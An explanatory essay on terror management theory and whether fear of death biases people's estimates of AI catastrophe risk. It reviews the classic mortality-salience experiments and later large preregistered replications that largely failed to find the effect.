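# Does Fear of Death Distort Judgement About AI Catastrophe?

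## What does terror management theory say, and how is it tested?

According to terror management theory, people hold and defend cultural beliefs and self-esteem partly to keep fear of death in check. Arguments that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control make people think about dying and about losing the people and institutions that would otherwise have outlasted them, so fear of death could plausibly affect how they judge these arguments. Some writers have used the theory to explain why this fear would make people too ready to believe in AI catastrophe, while others have used it to explain why the fear would make people dismiss the idea.

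A distortion here means a shift in belief caused by something other than evidence. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% in the morning, attends a funeral, and puts it at 10% in the evening without having learned anything about AI. That five-point rise is a distortion, even if 10% is closer to the truth. It would not be a distortion if the funeral led them to read the technical literature and they changed their estimate because of what they read. A distortion that leaves an estimate higher than the person's evidence supports is an upward bias, and one that leaves it lower is a downward bias.

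### Death, culture and self-esteem

The theory began with the anthropologist Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death* (1973). Like other animals, humans have a drive to stay alive, but they can also picture the future, so they know they will eventually die. Becker argued that this knowledge could produce paralysing dread. According to Simply Psychology's *Terror Management Theory*, he thought most people hold this dread down through "immortality projects", which are systems of meaning that let them feel some part of them will not perish.

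In 1986 the social psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's idea into a theory that experiments could test. They had started by asking why people need self-esteem. Their theory holds that people manage the fear of death through a cultural worldview and self-esteem. A cultural worldview is a shared account of reality that gives life order and purpose and sets standards for living well. Self-esteem is the belief that one is meeting those standards. People need both, because a worldview protects only those who believe they meet its standards. For example, believing in heaven does not comfort someone who is certain of being damned.

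The protection comes partly from the idea of a just world, in which bad things do not happen to good people, and partly from a promise of immortality. Literal immortality means surviving death, for instance as a soul or through reincarnation. Symbolic immortality means living on through something larger and longer-lasting, such as children, a body of work or a nation. In *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues, 2021), the theory's founders add close relationships as a third source of security, since friends and family confirm that one's beliefs are sound and one's life has value.

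*Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) argues that worldviews need defending because they are "essentially socially constructed fictions", which people can believe only while others around them agree. Someone who breaks the moral rules, or lives contentedly by different ones, weakens that agreement. The claim that worldviews depend entirely on agreement is strong, since many beliefs have support beyond consensus. The theory requires only that agreement reassures people and dissent unsettles them.

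The theory's main prediction is that if a worldview shields people from fear of death, reminding them of death should make them need that shield more. They should become warmer towards people who support their beliefs and harsher towards people who oppose those beliefs. Psychologists call being reminded of one's own death "mortality salience" and the resulting favouritism "worldview defence". The theory also predicts, for example, that raising self-esteem should reduce anxiety and that attacking a person's worldview should bring death to mind, but most of the research has studied the effect of the reminder.

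### The standard experiment

The usual experiment takes under half an hour and looks to participants like a personality study. They first complete a few filler questionnaires. Then half of them, chosen at random, write briefly about the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses and about what they think will physically happen to them as they die and afterwards. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) reports that about 80% of the studies in a large 2010 review used this method.

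The other half answer matching questions on another topic, commonly watching television or dental pain. Television is a neutral topic. *Not so terrifying after all?* explains that dental pain is a better comparison in one respect, because it is unpleasant without being deadly, so a difference between the groups cannot come from discomfort alone. The difference could still come from other things that death brings to mind and dental pain does not, such as uncertainty or a loss of meaning, and several rival theories are based on that possibility.

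Participants then have a delay of a few minutes, during which they fill in a mood questionnaire, do a puzzle or read something dull. In the classic version of the test that follows, they read two short essays about their own country. *When American college students contemplate their eventual death, how pro-US are they?* (Howard, Alvarez and colleagues) describes a typical American pair, both presented as the work of a foreigner. One essay praises the country's freedom and safety, and the other complains about income inequality and self-centred Americans. Participants rate how likeable, intelligent and knowledgeable each author seems. The researchers combine these ratings into a single score that rises with approval of the patriotic author and falls with approval of the critic. If the people who wrote about death score higher on average than the people who wrote about television, the difference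 is worldview defence.

The score measures which author people prefer, not whether they changed their mind about a fact, let alone a probability. Nearly three-quarters of the studies in the 2010 review measured attitudes of some kind. Applying their results to estimates of AI risk therefore requires assuming that what makes people like their own side more also makes them misjudge evidence.

### Why the theory needs the delay

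Much of the theory now depends on the delay, which came out of early experiments where people who dwelt on death at length showed *less* worldview defence than people who thought about it briefly. That is a strange pattern if fear of death drives the effect, so the theory's founders distinguished two kinds of defence, which they call proximal (immediate) and distal (delayed).

People use immediate defences while they are consciously thinking about death. They push the thought away, tell themselves that they are not at risk, or resolve to exercise more. These responses address the threat, but they only work for a while. After a few minutes, people are no longer thinking about death, but ideas about it come to mind unusually easily. This part of the theory draws on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more once they stop suppressing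 the thought. Exercise also cannot change the fact that everyone dies eventually. The delayed defences are supposed to begin at this point, when people turn to their worldview and their self-esteem, which have no logical connection with the danger. If an experimenter hands out the essays too early, people will still be suppressing the thought.

*Die at the Right Time* (Darrell, 2018) describes a 2004 experiment on sunbathing that illustrates the difference. Immediately after a reminder of death, women expressed stronger intentions to protect their skin from the sun. When there was a delay after the reminder, women whose self-esteem depended on their looks became more interested in tanning, which is unhealthy but could make them feel more attractive.

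Immediate defences need not be sensible, however. Writing about COVID-19, Pyszczynski and colleagues count playing down the virus as an immediate defence, along with handwashing and keeping one's distance. Because the same mechanism covers both kinds of response, it is harder to predict how people who are frightened will respond to a warning.

To test whether the hidden stage exists, researchers measure death-thought accessibility, meaning how readily death-related ideas come to mind. They usually ask participants to complete word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffin" or "coffee". In a common version, six of 25 fragments can form a death-related word, and a participant's score is the number they complete that way. If the theory is right, this score should fall just after the writing task and rise after the delay.

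Another test keeps thoughts of death from becoming conscious. *Subliminal Exposure to Death-Related Stimuli Increases Defense of the Cultural Worldview* reports three experiments in which participants saw death-related stimuli too briefly to notice them. Participants then favoured people who praised their worldview over people who challenged it, much as they did after the ordinary writing task. This fits the theory well, since the immediate defences have no conscious thought to suppress and no delay should be needed.

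The two-stage account makes the theory harder to disprove, because when an experiment finds nothing, a defender can always say that the delay was too short or too long. Researchers have seldom fixed its length, and Darrell notes that most studies specify a number of filler tasks rather than minutes. The predicted dip in death-related thoughts right after the reminder is also in doubt. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), which involved 22 laboratories, found that death-related words came most readily with no delay.

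### Two founding experiments

In the first published test of the prediction, Rosenblatt and colleagues gave questionnaire packets to 24 municipal court judges in a large city in the American Southwest, and 22 returned them. Half of the packets included the two questions about death. Every judge then filled in a mood checklist, read a realistic case file on a woman charged with prostitution, and set the bond she would have to post to be released before trial. The researchers chose this charge because it is a moral one, and they chose judges because judges are trained to decide on the facts.

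Judges who had written about death set an average bond of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The mood checklist showed no differences between the groups, which counts against the explanation that the death questions had put the judges in a bad mood.

The ninefold difference is striking but fragile, though the study still opens many accounts of the theory. The result only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up by chance less than one time in twenty if the reminder had no effect. The published figures imply that individual bonds varied by something like $440 around their group's average, so a few very high bonds could account for much of the gap. The comparison judges also simply did not get the death questionnaire, whereas comparison groups in later studies wrote about topics such as television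 or dental pain. Popular summaries, including Simply Psychology's, often say mistakenly that the judges were given a neutral topic. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of thinking about death from the effect of answering two disturbing questions about anything.

A second experiment in the same article asked a sharper question. If people defend their own values, and not just the law, then a reminder of death should make only those who disapprove of prostitution more punitive. The researchers surveyed 78 students and compared the third who disapproved most with the third who disapproved least:

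| Students' attitude to prostitution | Average bond after death questions | Average bond without them |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | $414 | $78 |
| Favourable | $146 | $118 |

Only the students who disapproved of prostitution reacted reliably to the reminder. This is better evidence for the theory than the judges' result, because the theory predicted both who would react and who would not. The disapproving students also did not rate the experimenter more harshly, which again suggests something more specific than irritation. Without the reminder, however, they set the lowest bonds of any group. The difference from the other students was small enough to be chance, but an unusually lenient comparison group would make the effect of the reminder look bigger than it was.

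In further experiments in the series, students reminded of death recommended a larger reward for a woman who had helped the police catch a mugger. The following year, *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990) examined reactions to people with different beliefs instead of rule-breakers. In one experiment, Christian participants reminded of death rated a fellow Christian more favourably and a Jewish person less favourably.

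The other founding experiment, Study 1 of a 1994 article by Greenberg, Pyszczynski, Solomon and two colleagues, used the essays about America. American participants wrote about their own death or about watching television, then read a pro-American and an anti-American essay and evaluated each author. Those who had written about death favoured the pro-American author over the critic by a wider margin. The article also reported that a brief reminder of death produced more worldview defence than a deeper one, a puzzle that led to the two-stage account. In follow-up experiments, the researchers either distracted participants after the reminder or had them keep death in mind. Only the distracted participants favoured the pro-American author over the critic.

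Study 1 became the model for many later experiments. Because it was so typical, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) chose it for *Many Labs 4*, a replication in 21 laboratories that did not find the effect.

### How large the effect seemed in 2010

Comparing experiments that measure dollars with experiments that measure ratings requires a common scale. An effect size called *d* provides one, by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores:

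$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

For example, Rife and colleagues cite an experiment in which one group completed 0.36 more death-related words than the others. Scores typically varied by about one word from person to person, so *d* was 0.37. A similar measure, *g*, adds a small correction for studies with few participants. *r* measures the strength of an association from −1 to 1, where 0 means none.

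By 2010, Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher had combined 277 experiments on mortality salience, from 164 articles, in a meta-analysis, a statistical average across studies. They found an *r* of about .35. Sætrevik and Sjåstad give the figure as a *d* of 0.82, which is roughly equivalent and is large by the standards of social psychology. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had thought about death would show more worldview defence than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 72% of the time. Effects were stronger among Americans and students. They were also stronger in studies with longer delays, as the two-stage account would suggest. This was the accepted estimate, and anyone who used the theory at the time to explain attitudes to a frightening prospect could cite hundreds of supporting experiments.

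Publication bias is the tendency for journals to publish significant results while null results go unpublished. It can inflate the average effect in published studies, especially when the studies are small, because a small study can reach significance only by finding a large difference. With eleven people in each group, as in the judges' experiment, the observed *d* has to be at least 0.89. The typical study in this literature had perhaps 25 people in each group, which lowers the threshold to about 0.57. If the true effect were 0.2 and journals published only significant results in the expected direction, published studies of that typical size would average about 0.7, which is not far from what Burke and colleagues found.

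That scenario is extreme. If researchers settled beforehand what would count as success, it would require implausibly many unpublished studies. Only about one study in ten would succeed if the true effect were 0.2, so 277 published experiments would imply some 2,600 unpublished ones. Far fewer failures would be necessary if researchers could try several outcome measures, drop some participants, or look for the effect only among people with low self-esteem, because many would-be failures would turn into successes before publication.

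The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plans before they collect or analyse the data, so that readers can tell a prediction from a pattern noticed afterwards. Sætrevik and Sjåstad registered six hypotheses for their first experiment, including the classic one about patriotic essays, and then had to report the result of each. Preregistration was rare in psychology when the studies in the 2010 average were done. In 2022, Sætrevik and Sjåstad could point to few, if any, preregistered direct replications with open data that showed a robust effect of mortality salience.

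## Which way would thoughts of death push a judgement about AI catastrophe?

Some argue that fear of death makes people overestimate the risk from AI, because they project their terror onto it. Others argue that people dismiss the risk because they avoid thinking about death. Still others argue that AI enthusiasts discount the dangers because they hope the technology will save them from dying. These biases could all exist in different people, and terror management theory does not straightforwardly imply any of them.

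### Three claims about fear and AI

The projection claim circulates in online forums about AI risk, and some of its supporters say they were once terrified of AI themselves. In their account, a person who can't bear some pain or dread unrelated to AI turns their attention to an outside threat big enough to explain the feeling. Their racing heart makes the threat seem closer, and they look for more arguments about it. None of this relieves the original pain, so the dread keeps coming back. If many members of a community do this, their agreement can look like independent confirmation.

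Supporters of this view usually accept that AI may be dangerous. They think fear has distorted which arguments people emphasise and how certain they feel. One sign, they suggest, is that people's bodies react as if to an emergency, even though nobody can solve the problem in the next few minutes.

Some other forum members objected that they felt no terror and still thought AI would probably wipe out humanity, so terror cannot be necessary for the belief. Another described a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless they open a five-digit combination lock. At one combination per second, trying all 100,000 takes almost 28 hours, so the danger is real even though the next few minutes will probably not settle anything. Defenders of the projection claim replied that panic would not help the prisoner. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the prisoner's judgement is biased, because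 someone who is panicking can still accurately estimate their chance of dying.

Critics also complained that the explanation fits anything people care about, from the environment to a baseball team. One participant suggested testing it by measuring people's mood and heart rate, then seeing whether those who take up a practice that improves their mental health become less likely to believe in the risk. If projection inflates estimates of the risk, they should fall as the fear subsides, but if avoidance holds them down, they should rise because people would no longer need to avoid the subject.

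So far the forums offer only anecdotes. One participant traced years of worry about nuclear war and environmental collapse to fear of their own death. Another recognised the whole pattern in their past behaviour but still thought AI might kill everyone, even after they had stopped behaving that way.

Projection is also hard to reconcile with terror management theory, which holds that people cling to beliefs that make death less frightening. Believing that everyone will soon die makes death more frightening and rules out symbolic immortality. Anyone who uses the theory to explain this belief has to say what comfort the belief provides.

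PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, makes the avoidance claim in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide to help supporters persuade others. According to the guide, people cope with bad news through denial and compartmentalisation (keeping a belief separate from the rest of their thinking so that it changes nothing). It says people are especially prone to denial about their own death, which makes it comforting to dismiss AI safety as a cult or a marketing ploy.

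The same guide lists more ordinary reasons for doubt: every past prediction of the end of the world has failed, most new technologies have done more good than harm, and the arguments about AI are technical. Someone who cites the failed predictions is reasoning from evidence, whether well or badly. To show that fear of death also matters, PauseAI would need to find that, among people who know the same facts, those who avoid thinking about death reject the risk more often. The guide also assumes that AI is dangerous. If the evidence for catastrophe were weak, disbelief would not need a psychological explanation.

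PauseAI's most concrete example has more to do with ego than with death. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, on why he took so long to worry. Bengio said it is hard on the ego to accept that decades of one's own work might endanger humanity, and that he had not wanted to think about it much. Terror management theory could explain this, since it treats self-esteem as a shield against fear of death, but Bengio's account works just as well without that fear.

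*What AI Has To Do With Death*, by the Buddhist chaplain Alex Sarkissian, makes the hope claim. Sarkissian notes that several of the people who lead or fund AI development also want to defeat ageing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has put hundreds of millions of dollars into anti-ageing companies, and the investor Peter Thiel wants his body frozen after death so that he can be revived. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has argued that slowing AI down amounts to murder, because advanced AI could prevent many deaths. Sarkissian thinks a longing to escape human vulnerability motivates both projects and adds to the rush to build AI.

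These investments show that some powerful people want to live longer, but not that the wish has lowered anyone's estimate of the danger. Investors in AI also have an obvious financial reason to play the danger down. Sarkissian acknowledges that some people who hope to transcend death through technology take extinction seriously. Sarkissian also doesn't attribute public concern about extinction to unconscious fear of death, but does warn that alarm can turn into a panic as frantic as the rush to build AI.

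One reader replied that fear of death leads people both to avoid the subject and to speed up the things that could cause human extinction. Another pointed out that Becker would probably have counted Buddhism among the elaborate systems people have built to cope with death. That is a fair objection to anyone who offers this sort of diagnosis, since they too have a worldview to protect.

### How often speakers explain their opponents psychologically

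In long public interviews, people who disagree about extinction risk mostly argue about AI itself. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast have said about AI. The September 2026 version covers episodes 1 to 493. Two language models separately summarised each guest's views and broke them down into premises that lead to a conclusion. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. The models found 1,943 conclusions about AI. Of the 209 about extinction risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

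The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the earliest point at which each pair diverged. Across 7,477 pairs, about 40% of these divergences concerned what causes what, and another 26% were competing forecasts. Only 11% were about values. Truong and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the mechanism that each one described, and a few of those mechanisms explain why the other side is mistaken:

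| Speaker's view of extinction risk | Explanation of the other side | Number of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Complacency and denial | 6 |
| Optimistic | Fear learned from fiction and culture | 2 |
| Optimistic | Men's anxiety about losing status to AI | 1 |
| Optimistic | An error resembling religious belief | 1 |

Fear of death is not among these explanations. The closest is the pessimists' suggestion that researchers and institutions deny the risks because they find them unsettling. By comparison, 12 speakers argued that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity, and 10 argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

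Podcast guests may be more polite about their opponents than people in online forums, and the models may have dropped passing remarks about motives when they summarised hours of conversation. The counts also don't measure whether the explanations are correct. Truong and colleagues make no claim about why people hold their views, and someone could give a purely technical argument for a conclusion they reached out of fear.

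### What the theory predicts for four people

According to terror management theory, people defend whatever gives their lives meaning. The theory's prediction about AI therefore depends on what gives a particular person's life meaning, and on whether an argument about AI catastrophe supports or undermines it. The predictions below assume a delay after the reminder of death, as in the standard experiment. They are derived from the theory and have no experimental results to support them.

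An engineer might see technological progress as humanity's great achievement and their own work as a small but lasting part of it. An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe implies that the latest product of this progress could destroy everything that came before. A reminder of death should make the engineer think less of people who make the argument. If the engineer's defence of progress extends to beliefs about facts, the reminder should also lower their estimate of the risk. But the engineer could instead defend progress by trusting that safety research will solve the problem. They might then admire the people giving the warnings and still expect things to turn out well.

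A reminder of death should have the opposite effect on a member of a community that honours concern about AI, raising their estimate of the risk. People in this community earn respect by facing up to the danger, and those who work on it can feel that their lives matter. Warnings therefore support their worldview, and sceptics threaten it. Although the prospect of extinction is frightening, a sense of purpose and the approval of friends are reassuring. The projection claim lacked this source of comfort.

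That comfort probably has a limit, because someone who hopes to live on through having helped humanity survive needs humanity to survive. The work is urgent and may well succeed if the risk is 30%, but it is close to pointless at 99%. The theory might therefore predict a shift towards seeing the danger as serious but preventable, which would lead members who started out nearly certain of doom to lower their estimates.

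People who believe in an immortal soul expect to continue existing even if humanity ends. They depend less on symbolic immortality, so an extinction argument should threaten them less, and a reminder of death should provoke a weaker reaction to it. The direction of any reaction depends on the rest of their religion. If they believe God will not allow humanity to destroy itself, the argument contradicts their faith, and their estimate of the risk should fall. If their faith teaches that the world will end soon, a warning about AI might seem to confirm it.

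Finally, some people expect AI to extend life, perhaps indefinitely, which would be close to literal immortality. An argument for stopping AI threatens that hope. A reminder of death should make the hope more precious and the warning less welcome, which would lower their estimate of the risk. This is the theory's version of the hope claim. But people who expect to live for centuries also have the most to lose if AI kills everyone, so they could defend the same hope by insisting that developers make AI safe first.

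Both responses appeared in a forum discussion started by a 49-year-old who put the chance of extinction from AI within a century in double digits. The writer still gave the problem low priority, because they faced roughly a 50% chance of dying within three or four decades anyway. One reply urged caution about slowing AI down, since about 150,000 people die every day. Another argued that AI was now more likely than ageing to kill the writer. Wanting faster AI because one will otherwise die is a preference about which risks to take. It distorts judgement only if it changes how likely catastrophe seems, and this writer's estimate stayed high despite a pressing fear of death.

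### Polarisation without a change in the average

If reminders of death push people towards the worldviews they already hold, we should expect them to polarise judgements about AI catastrophe. Suppose 100 people each estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Half belong to a community that honours concern about AI, half believe in technological progress, and for simplicity both halves start with an average estimate of 20%. After a reminder of death, everyone in the concerned half moves up 6 percentage points and everyone in the other half moves down 6. The two halves now average 26% and 14%, but the average for the whole group is still 20%.

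An experiment that compared only the overall averages would find no effect, even though every participant had moved. The overall spread of answers would not help much either. If estimates within each half typically varied by 15 points around their average, the spread across the whole group would grow only to about 16.2 points. To detect the effect, researchers would have to measure people's worldviews first and then compare how the two halves responded.

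The average changes when the halves are unequal. If *p* is the share of people who move up 6 points and everyone else moves down 6, then

$$\text{change in the average} = 6p - 6(1-p) = 6(2p-1)$$

The average rises by 2.4 points if 70% of the sample comes from the concerned community and falls by 2.4 points if 30% does. Two research teams could therefore report opposite effects of thinking about death even if their studies differed only in whom they recruited.

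In real groups, people on opposite sides of an issue may not react equally. In the bond-setting experiment with students, only those who disapproved of prostitution reacted reliably. If only the concerned half reacted in the AI example, the average would rise by 3 points, and a careless reader might conclude that fear of death makes people in general more worried about AI.

The theory could still predict that most people's judgements would shift in the same direction if nearly everyone defended the same belief. The best candidate is the belief that humanity will continue, since every form of symbolic immortality depends on it. An extinction argument threatens that belief whatever a person thinks of technology, so reminders of death might make most people resist the argument. This is probably the strongest case for the avoidance claim within terror management theory. The effect would still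 have to outweigh the influence of more specific worldviews, such as that of a community that rewards concern.

Immediate defences could also shift readers' judgements in the same direction, because someone reading about extinction is consciously thinking about death. But these defences include both playing down a danger and guarding against it, so a frightened reader might either dismiss the warning or join a campaign.

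### Can a theory that fits every direction be refuted?

One can find a worldview to fit any result after the fact, so this kind of reasoning gives no grounds for expecting one outcome over another. If a reminder of death raised engineers' estimates of AI risk, one could say they were defending their reputation for responsibility. If it lowered the estimates, one could say they were defending progress. If it had no effect, perhaps the two tendencies cancelled out.

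Researchers could still make the theory falsifiable by preregistering a prediction for each group. They could measure how strongly each participant believes in technological progress and how much their friends admire concern about AI, and fix the delay between the reminder of death and the questions about AI. The predictions would fail if the groups responded alike. If reminders of death raised everyone's estimates of the risk by the same amount, a simpler explanation would be that people in a gloomy mood expect worse things to happen. If believers in progress became more worried and the concerned community less so, the results would be even harder to reconcile with the theory.

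Predicting the direction would work best for people with one dominant worldview, but many of the people whose judgements about AI matter most have several. A safety researcher at an AI company may believe in progress, belong to a community that respects concern about AI, and hope that AI will cure ageing. According to the theory, thoughts of death would lower this person's estimate of the risk through the belief in progress and the hope for a cure, and raise it through the community's values. The theory provides no way to weigh these effects. An experimenter could make one of the commitments more prominent and see whether the response changed, but a commentator diagnosing the researcher from a distance cannot.

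### The links that any such claim needs

Saying that fear of death has distorted someone's view of AI catastrophe combines several claims:

1. *AI warnings raise thoughts of death.* A vivid story about everyone dying probably does, but a dry sentence about a 5% chance of extinction may not. The projection and hope claims can skip this step, because they start from a fear that is already there. They need evidence that a lasting fear of dying has the same effect as a reminder.
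2. *Thoughts of death trigger worldview defence.* *Many Labs 4* did not find this effect.
3. *The defence reaches judgements about AI.* Someone can dislike a person who warns about AI without changing their own estimate of the risk.
4. *Its direction is known.* Otherwise, the claim amounts to saying that fear has moved the estimate somewhere.
5. *It is large enough to matter.* A shift from 20% to 26% would be measurable in a big study but would explain little of the disagreement between someone who says 1% and someone who says 50%.

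If each of these five links has a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 17%. Effects also tend to shrink as they pass along a chain. If AI warnings correlate at 0.3 with thoughts of death, those thoughts at 0.3 with worldview defence, and defence at 0.3 with estimates of AI risk, and warnings affect estimates only by this route, then warnings and estimates would correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. If estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to warnings would shift the average estimate by about half a percentage point.

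## Do reminders of death really make people defend their worldview?

For fear of death to distort views about AI in the way terror management theory describes, thoughts of death must make people defend their worldview. Hundreds of small published experiments suggest that they do. Over the past decade, researchers have repeated the test with larger samples and, in most cases, analysis plans written beforehand. They have found either no effect or one far smaller than the published average.

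### Many Labs 4

The biggest of these tests began as a study of replication. When a finding fails to replicate, people often suggest informally that the replicators botched the procedure or lacked some unwritten know-how. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff wanted to know whether expert advice helps replications succeed. They needed a finding that would probably replicate but might depend on such know-how, and original authors who were willing to help. They chose Study 1 of the 1994 article, which used essays for and against America.

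Twenty-one laboratories across the United States took part, testing more than 2,200 people in total. The organisers randomly assigned about half of the labs to work in-house, designing their own version from the published article without asking any experts. The other labs followed a shared protocol that included advice and informal tips from several of the original authors.

Neither the author-advised labs nor the in-house labs found the effect, though the author-advised labs should have found a larger one if expertise mattered. In the published analysis, which kept 17 labs and 1,550 people, *g* was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had written about death would show more worldview defence than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 52% of the time. For the average effect in the 2010 review, the figure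 is 72%. Even the top of the interval corresponds to only 55%.

For the organisers this was "the worst possible outcome", because they could hardly measure how much expertise improves a replication if there was no effect to replicate. Klein and colleagues concluded that the 1994 result either was a false positive or depended on conditions that nobody fully understands or that no longer exist.

### Which participants should count?

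After the first version of the paper appeared, Chatard, Hirschberger and the theory's co-founder Pyszczynski (2020) replied that the organisers had not followed their own preregistered plan. The three critics read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each condition, or 80 per lab. When they kept only the labs that met this minimum, they found a significant effect in the same direction as the original.

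Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, found problems on both sides. The plan set a recruitment target of 40 people per condition, but its rule was to exclude a lab only if it had fewer than 60 people in total. Klein and colleagues had not applied that rule in their first version, so the critics were right that something was wrong, and the published version corrected it. The published version also discarded all data collected before the organisers registered their plan, about a quarter of the total. Hoogeveen and colleagues thought this was a waste, because it affected only in-house labs, which were free to design their own studies anyway, and the organisers had not looked at the data.

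Besides applying the size rule, the critics left all the in-house labs out of their main analyses. Together, the two changes cut the data to seven labs and 699 people.

Dropping the small labs from Many Labs 4 discards information without improving quality. Publication bias makes small published studies misleading, but Many Labs 4 pooled every lab's result, whatever it showed. A small lab's result was therefore noisy but not biased, and the average already gave it less weight.

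The two sides agreed more closely about which people to include. The original authors had advised that the effect might be limited to white participants born in the United States, or to those who also rated their American identity at 7 or more on a nine-point scale. This follows from the theory, since people should defend a worldview only if they hold it. In the author-advised labs, about 57% of participants met the looser condition and 34% met the stricter one. Many in-house labs had not collected the information needed to apply these conditions, so Klein and colleagues kept all of their participants even in the analyses that were meant to be strict.

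Hoogeveen and colleagues decided not to pick a winner. They listed five choices about whom to include, which produced 45 distinct data sets, and analysed every one. For each they calculated a Bayes factor. A conventional test that finds nothing significant leaves two possibilities open: there may be no effect, or there may be too little data to see it. A Bayes factor helps to separate them by comparing how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

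$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{\text{probability of the data if there is no effect}}{\text{probability of the data if there is an effect}}$$

A value of 10 means that the data were ten times as probable if reminders of death have no effect as if they have one. A value near 1 means that the data barely favour either hypothesis. The calculation requires an assumption about how large the effect would be if it existed, and Hoogeveen and colleagues expected about 0.4 standard deviations. For six of the data sets, the table compares no effect with a positive effect that is the same in every lab.

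| Data included | People | Estimated effect | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs, everyone | 2,211 | 0.01 | 10.3 |
| Klein and colleagues' main analysis | 1,544 | 0.02 | 5.4 |
| Critics' choice of labs, everyone | 699 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| Critics' choice, white and US-born | 378 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Critics' choice, also strongly American | 225 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| All author-advised labs, white, US-born and strongly American | 272 | 0.05 | 2.8 |

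Given a Bayes factor of 10.3 against the effect, someone who was 90% sure of it beforehand should now be about 47% sure, and someone who was 50% sure should now be about 9% sure.

The critics' three data sets favour neither side, since all three intervals include zero and the Bayes factors are very close to 1. The estimate rises as the sample gets closer to the people who ought to react if the theory is right, but this pattern is fragile. The last two rows apply the same strict conditions to participants, but the last row also includes two smaller labs. Adding those 47 people cuts the estimate from 0.18 to 0.05.

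Of the 45 data sets, 43 favoured no effect, by factors of between 1.3 and 16.9. The other two favoured an effect, by factors of about 1.5 and 1.7. The sets overlap heavily, so the 43 results can't be counted as independent evidence. Still, no defensible choice of participants turns Many Labs 4 into good evidence for worldview defence. Assuming from the start that the effect is smaller, around 0.2, weakens the case against it but does not reverse it. Under that assumption, the fullest data set still favoured no effect by about five to one.

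Hoogeveen and colleagues also found evidence that the labs' results differed no more than chance would produce. If the effect depended on a skilled experimenter or on the mood of a particular campus, only some labs should have found it.

### Other places and other years

The labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, before and after Donald Trump's election as president. At least one of the original authors told the organisers that they personally would not run the study at such a time. The worry is reasonable because the experiment needs participants who see praise of America as support for their own worldview. In those months, some students who were usually patriotic may have heard it as support for one side in a bitter political fight. Klein and colleagues took steps to address this, though they accept that the political climate might matter.

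If the election was the problem, the effect should appear in other places and years. Sætrevik and Sjåstad ran their first experiment at a Norwegian university in the autumn of 2015, a year before the vote. In soundproofed booths, 101 psychology students wrote about either death or toothache. They then spent about five minutes naming the colours of words before reading essays for and against Norwegian security policies that protected democratic rights, followed by essays praising and criticising Norway. Both groups tended to prefer the patriotic author, by an average of 2.4 points on a nine-point scale after writing about toothache and 2.3 points after writing about death. The preference was 0.04 standard deviations smaller in the death group, although the theory predicts it should be larger. There was no significant effect for the essays about democratic rights either.

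Their second experiment tested 784 Americans online in July 2019, with a mood questionnaire to provide the usual delay. Again there was almost no effect, with a difference of 0.01 in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Trump was still president, so the political objection could apply here too, but Sætrevik and Sjåstad had asked participants about their politics. Conservatives were more patriotic overall, but the reminder of death affected them no differently from anyone else. If Trump's presidency had spoiled the experiment by putting left-leaning participants off patriotic essays, conservatives should still have shown the effect.

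The one significant result in that experiment went against the prediction. Sætrevik and Sjåstad had expected people who thought about death to share more of an imaginary million-dollar lottery prize with friends and charities, but those people said they would share less. One stray result like this is not surprising when researchers test several outcomes. In a field where researchers did not preregister their hypotheses, someone could easily have published it as evidence that thinking about death makes people protect their families.

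Schindler, Reinhardt and Reinhard (2021) thought earlier replications had neglected important details of method and theory. In *Defending one's worldview under mortality salience*, they first checked that their essays supported or opposed the worldview of students at a German university. They then ran two preregistered laboratory experiments, with 131 and 276 people, each with a period of distraction after the reminder of death. Participants read both essays in the first experiment and only one in the second. Neither experiment produced the predicted pattern in how credible participants found the essay writers.

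Their third experiment, with 1,356 people, was a registered study: the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before they collected the data, and agreed to publish the results whatever they showed. Participants read an essay that opposed their worldview and answered the five questions traditionally used to measure worldview defence. The reminder of death had no significant effect, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis that it has none. When Schindler and colleagues combined all three experiments, the effect size was *g* = 0.09, just short of significance.

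The table compares these results with those of Many Labs 4. Positive numbers mean more worldview defence after a reminder of death. The intervals in the last three rows are approximate, worked out from the sample sizes or the reported significance level.

| Test | People | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | 1,550 | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.17 |
| Sætrevik and Sjåstad, Norway | 101 | −0.04 | −0.43 to 0.35 |
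| Sætrevik and Sjåstad, United States | 784 | −0.01 | −0.15 to 0.13 |
| Schindler and colleagues, three experiments | 1,763 | 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.18 |

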